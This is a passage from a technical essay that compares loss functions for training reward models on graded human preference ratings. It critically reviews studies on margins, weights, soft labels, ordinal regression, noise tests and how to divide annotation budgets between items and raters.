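The strongest answer has no upper threshold, so F(c_upper − d) is 1 and the loss becomes −ln F(d − c_lower), which is the margin loss with a learned margin. The two methods differ for weaker answers because the margin loss has no ceiling, so it in effect treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues criticize all three older losses for having no model of how people choose a grade. That criticism applies well to the weights, but the margin loss is closer to their own method than the criticism suggests.

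### The same pair under each loss

Suppose the reward difference is 1, so the reward model gives the preferred response a 73% chance of winning. Training moves the difference in proportion to the slope of the loss, which we can call the push. A positive push makes the difference larger. The formulas are:

- plain Bradley-Terry: 1 − F(d)
- margin: 1 − F(d − m)
- weight: w × (1 − F(d))
- soft label: z − F(d)
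- ordinal regression: F(c_upper − d) + F(c_lower − d) − 1

The table uses the values given above and, for ordinal regression, assumed thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 in each direction, with a tie between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Loss | Much better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better, or a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
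| Weight of 3, 2 or 1 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.27 | no such answer |
| Soft label of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.44 |

The margin and the weight give similar pushes for "much better" here, but the pushes diverge as training continues. At a reward difference of 3, the push is still 0.50 with the margin but only 0.14 with the weight.

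Soft labels and ordinal regression can reduce the difference between the two scores as well as increase it. A soft label of 0.65 means that the preferred response should win 65% of the time, so a prediction of 73% is too high and the push on the difference is 0.65 − 0.73 = −0.08. With a margin or a weight, a "slightly better" answer always pushes the scores further apart, however far apart they already are.

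The pattern along a row matters more than its overall level. A developer can make every push larger by raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, but no learning rate can give the plain row the same pattern as any of the others.

### When raters disagree

Raters often give conflicting answers about the same pair or similar ones, and training settles at the point where the opposing effects of those answers on the scores balance. The next table shows that point for two groups of raters, using the same margins, weights, soft labels and thresholds. A positive number means A gets the higher score.

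| Loss | Three say A is much better, one says B is much better | Six say A is slightly better, four say B is much better |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Margin | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Weight | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Soft label | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Ordinal regression | 3.2 | −0.4 |

In the first group, 75% of raters prefer A, and the plain loss gives a reward difference of 1.1, which equals the log odds of that preference. The margin loss gives a difference of 3.7, which would mean that 98% of raters prefer A. A developer who uses margins therefore cannot read reward differences as log odds. The weights leave the difference at 1.1 because raters on both sides feel equally strongly.

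In the second group, the winning response depends on the loss. The plain loss and the margin loss favour A, the majority's choice. The weighted loss adds up the strengths, six for A and twelve for B, and favours B. Ordinal regression also favours B, and the soft labels produce a near-tie that leans towards B. Each loss contains a rule for weighing a minority's strong preference against a majority's weak one, the problem that Robbins thought observation could not settle. Developers usually choose a loss for its benchmark score, so they may adopt such a rule without noticing.

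### Results with margins and weights

Meta's developers compared helpfulness reward models trained with and without margins. Average accuracy on their own test data was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. The test data contained at most 14,000 comparisons, so a gain of half a point could be due to chance.

The gain was largest on pairs that raters had called "significantly better", where large margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. On the closest pairs, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the rewards, and recommends further work on calibrating them.

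A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) removed the margin because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew. Smaller differences between the paired responses may also have contributed. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" answers rose sharply as the models improved. Those answers have a margin of 0, so the margin doesn't change their loss.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran a fuller comparison in 2024. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on the same response comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. The overall score averages four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They also repeated the experiment starting from a model they had first trained to predict raters' separate helpfulness scores.

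| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The plain and margin losses had equal average scores, but the margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. The weighted loss scored highest from both starting points. However, using the better starting point raised the plain loss's average score by 1.2 points, exactly as much as weighting did, so most of the value of graded data could come from ratings of single responses. After one more adjustment, the best model reached 94.1 and led a public ranking of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

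Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also tried using the raters' written reasons. They trained models to write a justification and then name the better response. These models scored 88.1, while models trained only to name the better response scored 90.0.

RewardBench ignores the size of the reward difference, so these results show that strength ratings can help a reward model rank responses, but not that the model has learned how strong people's preferences are. Later work hasn't clearly confirmed that weights work better than margins. In the tests that *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports, weights beat margins in only 7 of 12 settings.

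### Learned thresholds

Ordinal regression shares a problem with the plain loss. If a reward model can place every training pair in the right range, it can always lower the loss by scaling up all its scores and thresholds. Suppose a pair is rated "slightly better" and has a reward difference of 1, between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5. The model gives that rating a probability of 0.24. Doubling every score and threshold raises the probability to 0.46, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99, without changing the order of the responses.

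Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution exists in this case, and observed the thresholds growing without limit in practice. They therefore add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (sum of the squared thresholds)

The constant λ keeps both the thresholds and the scores small. Developers no longer have to pick margins by hand, but they still have to choose λ. The researchers found that values between 0.1 and 5 worked, depending on the model and the dataset. With λ at 0.1, the thresholds sometimes jumped from one stable level to another during training, and the researchers excluded versions of the model saved during these jumps.

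They tested a symmetric loss, which uses the same thresholds for both responses, and an asymmetric one, which learns a separate set for each direction. They suggest that asymmetry could capture raters' habits, such as criticizing more readily than praising. It's hard to see how, because "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same answer on this scale. Separate thresholds could capture a tendency to favor the first or second response, but randomizing the order deals with that more simply.

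A third version, the all-threshold loss, adds up a penalty for every threshold that the reward difference is on the wrong side of, so a prediction several answers away from the rater's gets a larger penalty than one that is only one answer away. It doesn't calculate the probability of an answer.

### The 2026 comparison

The experiments covered 12 settings, combining three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr), two datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench). Symmetric ordinal regression had the best average score in seven settings. Weights were best in two, and margins, soft labels and the all-threshold loss were best in one each.

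Averaged over the 12 settings, the symmetric method scored 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for weights, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. Compared with the best of the three older methods in each setting, it ranged from 4.1 points better to 3.9 points worse.

Each result comes from a single training run, and some of the variation is probably luck. The researchers' noise tests give a rough idea of how much. The RewardBench score was 80.8% when they altered 75% of the training labels by one step, and 84.6% when they altered all of them. More noise shouldn't help, so two runs can apparently differ by almost four points by chance. The asymmetric version averaged 67.6%, 3.5 points below the symmetric one, although it has only three more thresholds to learn. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that people's preferences are symmetric, but unstable training seems at least as likely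 an explanation.

The main results also leave out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the degree of preference, so they only compare ways of using the degree with one another.

### Predicting the strength of a preference

Ordinal regression can predict both which response a rater will prefer and which answer they will give on the scale. On 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, the symmetric method predicted the exact answer 29.7% of the time, and 72.5% of its predictions were within one step. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives higher figures in its introduction and main text, about 55% exact and 85% within one step, but those come from validation data for HelpSteer3, where the raters' scores are distributed differently.

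About 22% of HelpSteer2 comparisons have an overall score of 0, and another 33% have a score of 1 or −1, so always predicting a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time. The model does better than that, but it is still far from predicting strength reliably. It was exactly right 60.2% of the time on its training data, so much of what it learned about strength didn't carry over to new comparisons.

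Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether adding thresholds after training gives the same benefit. They trained models with margins, weights and soft labels, froze them, then fitted thresholds to their reward differences. Among these models, the highest share of answers predicted exactly was 16.1%, and the highest share predicted within one step was 48.7%. The researchers conclude that the thresholds and the reward model must be trained together.

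That conclusion is too strong, because all three frozen models did worse than always predicting a tie. Very wide thresholds around zero would have made every prediction a tie, so the fitting must have gone badly wrong. The weighted model's predictions were off by at least three steps in 56% of cases. One likely cause is that the researchers fitted the thresholds to the training pairs, where an overfitted model gives unusually large reward differences. Fitting them to comparisons the model had never seen would be a fairer test.

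### Smaller errors or a smaller scale

The researchers measured the size of a reward model's mistakes by recording the gap between the two scores whenever it scored the worse response higher. On RewardBench, the plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 such errors with an average gap of 3.83. The symmetric ordinal model made 282 with an average gap of 0.50, which is 87% smaller. The paper presents this as evidence of much better calibration.

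Multiplying all of a model's scores by 0.13 would also shrink its average error by 87%, without changing any rankings. The two models almost certainly use different scales, because the plain loss keeps falling as score differences grow, even on pairs the model has already learned, whereas the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small. In the paper's plots of ordinal models with this penalty, average scores on new data stay between about −2 and 2.

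The largest errors suggest that scale explains most of the 87%. The plain model's largest error was about 20, or 5.2 times its average, and the ordinal model's was about 2.5, or 5.0 times its average. Dividing all the plain model's errors by 7.6 would make both its average and its maximum nearly match the ordinal model's. A developer can make the same correction before training the language model by rescaling the rewards or raising β. A better comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical reward difference on the pairs it ranked correctly, but the paper doesn't report that figure for the plain model.

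A change of scale can't explain why the ordinal model made 35% fewer errors. That reduction is the paper's only direct evidence that ordinal regression beats the plain loss, and it comes from one run of each. The error count is also hard to reconcile with the main results. 282 errors in 2,985 tasks imply an accuracy of 90.6%, but the same method averaged 84.3% over the four categories. Averaging by category may account for some of the gap, or the two analyses may have used different versions of the model.

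### The noise tests

Afsharrad and colleagues trained the symmetric method on HelpSteer2 labels they had damaged. In one test they moved labels by a single step, and in the other they replaced labels with answers drawn at random. The table gives the average RewardBench scores. Training on the undamaged labels gave 84.3%.

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
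| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The procedure moved each label one step up or down with equal probability, independently of the others. The stable scores therefore show that the method tolerates small random errors, which is useful but much less surprising than tolerating consistent bias. The paper calls the changes "systematic shift noise", says they represent raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, and attributes the stable scores to learned thresholds that absorb such biases. But the shifts were not common to all raters, or even to one rater, so there was no consistent bias to absorb.

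One-step changes also hardly affect what RewardBench measures. They can turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better", but not into a preference for the other response, so no recorded preference switched sides even when every label was changed. Random replacement does reverse preferences. Three of the seven possible answers favour the other response, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences, and the scores fell accordingly.

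To test for systematic bias, the researchers could have shifted every label one step towards the stronger end. Learned thresholds should fit the shifted labels fairly well, although the distinction between "better" and "much better" would be lost. A harder test would shift only some raters' labels, or only the labels for one topic, because a shared set of thresholds can't fit both shifted and unshifted labels.

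### Strength estimated by several reward models

Many datasets contain only plain choices, and some researchers have tried to recover the strength of those preferences without asking anybody again. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, did this with a group of reward models, known as an ensemble:

1. Train ten reward models on the same comparisons, shown in a different random order each time.
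2. For each comparison, calculate the score of the chosen response minus the score of the other under each model.
3. Take the average of the ten differences as the strength of the preference.

In Anthropic's comparisons, the average strength was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the ensemble ranked the two responses in the opposite order from the rater. In one such pair, a user had asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The average strength for that pair was −5.86. It was 0.003 for a pair in which both responses were similar questions about what kind of running the user had in mind, and 9.16 for a pair in which one response refused to give a singer's home address and the other supplied one.

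To check these estimates, the researchers had GPT-4 judge comparisons that the reward models had not trained on, and sorted them by estimated strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of the group nearest zero and 16.4% of the most negative group. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), an earlier report by the same researchers, also found that the ten models differed most on the pairs at the two extremes.

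They then trained new reward models by reversing the labels with the most negative strengths, subtracting the strength as a margin, or turning it into a soft label, F(strength). A strength of −5.86 becomes a soft label of 0.003, which nearly reverses the rater's choice. In both papers, the margin formula has the strength outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint, since the margins did change the results.

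The researchers then used these reward models to train language models based on Llama 2, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their responses with those of a model trained in the ordinary way, on 100 prompts of each kind. On harmful prompts, soft labels won 69 comparisons and lost 7. Reversing suspect labels did almost as well, with 66 wins and 10 losses, while margins alone had 22 wins and 6 losses. But for summaries of posts like those used in training, margins did better than reversed labels, winning 65 to 25 compared with 53 to 42. The researchers think this is because the summary data contain fewer wrong labels to correct.

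Much of the benefit on harmful prompts therefore seems to come from correcting doubtful choices rather than from knowing how strong the others were. The ensemble's only information about strength comes from the raters' choices, so its estimate is closer to a predicted share of votes than to the size of a preference. All ten models also learned from the same data, so a habit most raters share, such as favouring long answers, would look like a strong preference in every model. Sincere minority tastes would again look like mistakes, and here the method would reverse them.

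*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also replaces human grading with an automatic margin, one that changes with the reward model's confidence during training. The paper gives the expense of human annotation as the reason and reports better accuracy. An ensemble also avoids that expense, but it needs ten reward models before the main training starts.

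### Graded direct preference optimization

Developers can also use any of the four losses without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization replaces each response's reward with β times the logarithm of its probability ratio, so d becomes β times the difference between the two logarithms.

Subtracting a margin, often called an offset in this setting, requires a larger shift in probability when the preference is strong. The size of that shift depends heavily on β. If β is 0.1, a margin of 3 corresponds to a gap of 30 between the two logarithms, or a shift in relative probability by a factor of about 10 trillion. Over a 300-word response, that is an average increase of only about 10% in the probability of each word. With a β of 0.01, the same margin would require a gap ten times as large, so a developer can't simply copy margins from a reward model.

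A weighted version multiplies the loss, as Huang and colleagues did with weights based on agreement. A project could use stated degrees instead.

Soft labels limit how far training shifts the language model. With a soft label of 0.75 and a β of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the gap between the logarithms is 11, and widening the gap further raises the loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses soft labels in this kind of training and defines them as estimates of the true probability that one response wins, taken from the share of raters who chose that response or from scores given by an AI.

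Afsharrad and colleagues also derive an ordinal version of direct preference optimization, with learned thresholds and the same penalty to keep them small, but leave testing it to future work. The penalty would matter more here than in a reward model, because a reward model's scores can be rescaled afterwards if they grow too large, whereas in direct preference optimization such scores mean that the language model itself has moved far from the original.

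## When graded answers are worth more than plain choices

A graded answer takes a rater only slightly longer than a plain choice, because most of the time goes into reading the two responses. The extra seconds are worthwhile if a reward model learns more from the same number of comparisons. In their 2024 paper on ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues prove that it should if raters' answers meet certain conditions. Their experiment used simulated raters who met those conditions, and real raters may not.

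### The argument for finer labels

The argument has four steps:

1. The reward model should learn the population preference, the probability that a rater drawn at random prefers A.
2. Whatever the scale, the numbers that raters' answers stand for average out to the population preference for each pair.
3. The loss is linear in the label. The loss for a label of 0.75, for example, is three quarters of the loss for "A wins" plus a quarter of the loss for "B wins".
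4. Finer labels therefore contain less random noise, which lowers an upper limit on the reward model's loss on new comparisons.

Replacing a graded answer with a plain vote can add noise. Suppose a rater's answer stands for 0.75 in favor of A, and we record instead the result of a weighted coin toss that gives "A wins" three times in four. The vote has the same average as the graded answer, and because the loss is linear in the label, the average loss over many tosses equals the loss for 0.75. But a training set contains only one toss per answer, and a flexible reward model can partly fit the random results of those tosses.

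Liu and colleagues measure this danger with the Rademacher complexity R. To calculate it, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each of n training comparisons and looks for the reward model whose losses line up best with the signs. R is the average of that best score, divided by n. A standard result then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss on new comparisons ≤ loss on training comparisons + 2R + √(ln(1/δ) / n)

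Liu and colleagues prove that R is never larger with graded answers than with plain votes.

### Testing the premises

The population preference, meaning the share of people who would prefer one response to the other, is a sensible target for a developer who wants to predict votes. But it doesn't measure how large the difference between the responses is, because a pair on which nearly everyone agrees should get a label close to 1 whether the difference is large or small.

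The assumption that answers are right on average is much harder to meet. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any scale, some set of answers meets it. If 80% of people prefer A and the options are "better" (1), "the same" (0.5) and "worse" (0), the average is the correct 0.8 when 60% of raters answer "better" and 40% answer "the same". The proof shows that such answers are possible, but not that people give them.

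Liu and colleagues say their assumption about graded answers is no stricter than the usual one about plain choices. The two assumptions have the same mathematical form, but honest plain choices from a random sample of raters satisfy theirs automatically, while graded answers satisfy theirs only if each grade is also assigned the right number.

Calibration is not enough either, since a label of 0.75 can be right on average across many pairs and wrong for every one of them. Asking more raters won't correct this error if they all answer "slightly better".

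Linearity holds for the cross-entropy loss with soft labels but not for the margins, weights and ordinal regression described in the previous section, so the theorem doesn't cover those methods.

It does hold for a version of the hinge loss, which stops rewarding a larger difference once the reward difference reaches a set size C:

loss = z × max(0, C − d) + (1 − z) × max(0, C + d)

For any label z between 0.5 and 1, this loss is lowest when d equals C. Labels of 0.6 and 0.95 therefore lead to the same reward difference. Finer labels can reduce noise under this loss, but the reward model still doesn't learn how strong the preference is.

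The conclusion also doesn't establish how large the benefit is. R may be the same for graded answers and plain choices, as it is when raters use only the two ends of a graded scale. Even when R is smaller for graded answers, this only lowers an upper limit on the loss, so the loss itself may hardly change.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a five-point scale is better than a three-point scale. Suppose the population preference is 0.5. On a three-point scale, everyone might answer "the same", while on a five-point scale half might answer "A is better" and half "B is better". Both sets of answers are right on average, but the three-point answers have no noise.

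### The experiment with simulated raters

Liu and colleagues tested the theorem on a public collection of about 77,000 comparisons. It contained only plain choices, so they used a strong existing reward model with 27 billion parameters to estimate a probability for each pair. They treated this estimate as the true population preference and drew labels from it at random. A pair with a probability of 0.7, for example, received these labels:

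- plain choice: 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in 30%
- three answers: 1 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in 60%
- five answers (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1): 0.8 in two thirds of cases and 0.5 in one third

The labels from all three methods average 0.7 by construction, so they meet the assumption. Their variances (average squared distances from 0.7) are 0.21, 0.06 and 0.02.

The researchers then trained two small models from 2024, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). They measured how often each model ranked the better response first, on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on RewardBench. Each figure for the cross-entropy loss is an average of five runs.

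| Labels | Llama, held-out comparisons | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama with hinge loss, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 93.3% | 76.7% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| Three answers | 93.6% | 80.2% | 85.8% | 76.2% |
| Five answers | 93.7% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 76.6% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

Using five answers instead of two raised Llama's RewardBench accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and most of that gain came from adding a tie to the two plain choices. This fits the variances, which fall much more from two answers to three than from three to five. With the hinge loss, the gain was only 0.8 points. On held-out comparisons, the gain was 0.4 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs.

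The experiment confirms that less noisy labels can help when they are right on average. It can't show whether people's graded answers are right on average, because a reward model produced all the labels.

The simulated raters also had an advantage that real raters lack. When the true probability was 0.7, 30% of the plain votes went to the less popular response, but every graded label was either a tie or a vote for the more popular one. A real rater who prefers the less popular response would say so on any scale. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing all votes for the less popular response, which a graded scale wouldn't do in practice.

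The researchers also chose the amount of noise. The large reward model's scores implied probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most pairs, so they divided its reward differences by 20/3 before converting them to probabilities. A difference of 5 then gave a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.993, so plain votes on such a pair went against the large model's ranking 32% of the time instead of 0.7%.

Liu and colleagues justify this by pointing to two datasets, including HelpSteer2, in which many preferences are weak. But those datasets record how strong preferences are, and almost everybody can share a weak preference. If fewer people disagree than the researchers assumed, plain votes are less noisy and finer labels can improve on them less.

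The researchers also chose the training settings, such as the learning rate, that worked best with the exact probabilities. Noisy plain votes might have needed gentler training, so the comparison may somewhat understate how useful they can be.

### A biased answer against a noisy one

A worked example shows what happens when graded answers are not right on average. Suppose 90% of people prefer A. A plain vote is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its average squared error is

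0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

Now suppose every rater answers "slightly better" and the developer reads this as 0.75. The squared error from one answer is then (0.75 − 0.9)², or 0.0225, a quarter of the error from one plain choice.

A reward model, however, in effect averages the answers to pairs it treats as similar. With n independent votes on similar pairs, the squared error of the average plain vote falls to 0.09/n, while that of the average graded answer stays at 0.0225 because the graded answers are all wrong in the same direction. The two methods are equally accurate at n = 4, and plain votes are more accurate above that. With 100 votes, the typical error is 3 percentage points for the plain average and still 15 for the graded average.

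The number of votes needed to reach this crossover depends heavily on how well 0.75 fits the pair:

| True population preference | Squared error of one plain vote | Squared error of a constant 0.75 | Votes at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.0225 | 11 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 84 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 | never |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 64 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0576 | fewer than 1 |

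The case in the last row is plausible. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines reserved "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of taste. A spelling error is a minor difference, but almost everyone would choose the version without it. Treating "slightly better" as 0.75 would then be worse than recording a single plain vote.

If raters met Liu and colleagues' assumption, the gain could be large. For a population preference of 0.9, they would have to answer "slightly better" (0.75) 40% of the time and "better" (1) 60% of the time. The variance would be 0.015, compared with 0.09 for a plain vote, so one graded answer would be as informative as six plain votes.

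Graded answers should therefore help most when a dataset is small or a kind of prompt is rare, because the reward model then has few similar pairs to average over. As the dataset grows, noise in the plain votes matters less and any bias in the graded answers matters more. *Llama 3* reports that the benefit of its margin shrank as more data was collected, which fits this pattern, although a margin is a different way of using the grades.

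RewardBench would miss most of this bias, because it doesn't measure the size of the reward difference. But with a target of 1.10 instead of 2.20, a language model would gain half as much reward from an improvement that 90% of people want.

### More pairs or more raters

A developer with money for more judgements can buy new pairs or ask more people about the same pairs. For plain votes, a simple calculation favours new pairs. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer responses that cite a source. The population preference averages 0.7 over such pairs but varies from pair to pair, with a variance of 0.04. Votes on the same pair vary too, with an average variance of 0.17. If the developer buys B votes and puts k of them on each pair, then

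squared error of the estimated average = (0.04 × k + 0.17) / B

With 1,000 votes, the typical error is 1.4 percentage points when each pair gets one vote and 2.4 points when each gets ten. Repeated votes on a pair make its label less noisy, but at ten votes per pair, the votes cover only 100 pairs instead of 1,000.

If graded answers were right on average and cut the variance within a pair from 0.17 to 0.03, the same formula gives an error of 0.8 points for one answer on each of 1,000 pairs. Getting the same error with plain votes would take 3,000 pairs. But if the grades were consistently 5 points too high, that bias alone would be larger than any of the errors just calculated.

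Li and colleagues compared two ways of allocating 50,000 votes when training autoraters, which are language models that judge responses. One set had 5,000 pairs of responses with ten votes each, and the other had 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair in the role of a randomly chosen persona.

The autorater had to output the probability that a rater would prefer B. For pairs with ten votes, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a text containing the observed share of votes for B. Some versions also learned to write out reasoning first. For pairs with one vote, they used reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, which works like the Brier-score payment to raters described earlier. The model can therefore learn to output the true share even though it is trained on only one vote per pair. A second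 version used a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

The table compares the stated probabilities with ten new Gemini votes on each of 1,000 pairs. Its last column gives agreement with the majority of three human experts on a separate test, PandaLM.

| Model and training | Pairs × votes | Squared error | Agreement with Gemini majority | Agreement with human majority |
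|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 83.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuning with reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.103 | 82.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 87.1% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, logarithmic reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 85.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning with reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.103 | 81.2% | 71.9% |
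| Qwen 2.5 7B, Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, logarithmic reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.119 | 82.4% | 71.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that collecting one vote on each of many pairs is more efficient, which they attribute to the greater variety of prompts. The Brier results are consistent with this, but the two sets of votes went to different training methods, which could also explain the difference. Fine-tuning on text has a weakness here because it treats 0.7 and 0.1 as similarly wrong when the target is 0.8, while the Brier reward accounts for their distance from the target.

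Two other results suggest that the method may be the cause. With the logarithmic reward, Qwen had a larger squared error than either fine-tuned version, even though it was trained on ten times as many pairs. Rescaling the original Gemma's confidence by one fitted number, with no other change, gave a squared error of 0.084, lower than after fine-tuning on 50,000 votes. A cleaner test would use the Brier reward on both sets.

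The advantage was also smaller on human judgements. The Brier version agreed with the human majority about one percentage point more often than fine-tuning with reasoning did. Its F1 score, which also reflects how well a judge recognizes each possible verdict, was slightly lower for Gemma (0.62 against 0.63) and clearly lower for Qwen (0.56 against 0.64). Ten votes from one model in ten roles may vary in different ways from the votes of ten people.

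Training on probabilities made the autoraters less sensitive to the order of the responses. The original Qwen, asked directly for a probability, gave consistent verdicts in both orders for only 50% of pairs. This rose to 83% after fine-tuning and 90% with the Brier reward. The researchers had included every training pair in both orders, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

### How many raters per item

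Additional raters are more useful when a project needs to know which items divide people. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured this with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each of 3,113 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a small language model on the same 2,179 items each time, using answers from 3 to 100 people per item.

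He judged the model by how closely its probabilities matched the shares of people who gave each answer, and by whether it was least certain about the items on which people disagreed most. The table gives the improvement over training on the majority answer, as a percentage of the improvement with all 100 people.

| People per item | Match to the shares | Identifying divisive items |
|---|---|---|
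| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three people are usually enough to get the largest share roughly right, which matters most for the match. The level of disagreement also depends on the smaller shares, which take more votes to estimate. The pattern was similar in a dataset of conversations that many people had rated as safe or unsafe, where three raters achieved 90% of the improvement in the match but 62% of the improvement in identifying divisive items.

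These figures don't show that a developer should use three raters per pair. Kohli kept the items fixed and didn't test a single rater per item, and he notes that how to divide a budget between items and raters remains an open question. Going from three raters to ten on his training items takes about 15,000 more judgements, enough to put three raters on about 5,000 new items. The validation data used to decide when to stop training also included all 100 answers per item, which a project with three raters per item wouldn't have.

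Kohli also tested a free alternative, label smoothing, which adds the same amount of doubt to every label. In a task with two answers, every 1 might become 0.9 and every 0 might become 0.1. The best setting improved the match 57% as much as using all 100 people's answers did. Smoothing did not help the model identify divisive items. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, 0.49 with majority answers and 0.64 with everyone's answers.

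A test of graded answers should therefore include smoothed plain choices, because any softening of the labels may help. Liu and colleagues didn't include them, so some of the 4.3-point gain might have been available without grades. The comparison also tests whether the grades are informative. Graded labels should beat smoothed ones if "slightly better" and "much better" predict different levels of agreement. If graded labels do no better, the grades have added nothing beyond the effect of smoothing every label by the same amount.

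Accuracy in choosing the most popular answer was 77.8% using all 100 raters' answers per item and 76.9% using only the majority answer, a difference that could be due to chance. A benchmark that only counts correct rankings may likewise show little benefit from labels that greatly improve the predicted probabilities.

### Averaging votes or keeping them separate

A project that has several votes on a pair can average them into a soft label or train on them one at a time. The expected loss is the same either way, as the earlier example with four raters showed. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested whether the results are also the same, using 10,000 small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories.

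With all the votes on each photograph, training on soft labels did not differ meaningfully from training on one vote drawn at random for each pass through the data. The losses against the full distribution of votes were 0.510 and 0.505, respectively. Training on the majority answer gave a loss of 0.728, and label smoothing gave 0.626.

With only 5 to 50 votes per photograph, separate votes did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. At five votes, the loss was 0.560 with separate votes drawn at random and 0.586 with soft labels. None of the differences was significant after correction for the number of tests, but five runs per method were too few for any difference to reach significance. The losses were also erratic, and soft labels did worse with 50 votes than with 25, although more votes should help.

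Repeating the same vote had a clearer effect. Over 200 training passes, the loss was 0.503 when the program drew a new vote for every pass, and 0.669 when it kept each vote for 50 passes before replacing it, probably because the model had time to memorize the chance outcome of a single vote. Liu and colleagues trained their reward models for only two passes, which left much less opportunity for memorization, but both passes used the same plain votes.

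The study used one dataset and one kind of network, and image recognition is very different from comparing chatbot responses. Still, it gives projects a reason to store each rater's answer instead of only an average, since they can calculate soft labels from individual answers later but can't recover those answers from an average.

### Discarding weak preferences

Some projects collect weak preferences and then leave them out of training. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same answer and discarded "slightly better" and "marginally better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly reports keeping only the 291 of 821 judgements in which participants called one response "much better", and dropping 382 slight preferences and 148 ties.

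They did this because participants had repeated slight preferences less often than strong ones in the retest. But a less reliable answer can still be worth including. Under a simple model in which a rater picks the wrong response at random with some fixed probability, the information in an answer is roughly proportional to 2r − 1, where r is the repeat rate:

(2 × 0.586 − 1) / (2 × 0.739 − 1) = 0.36

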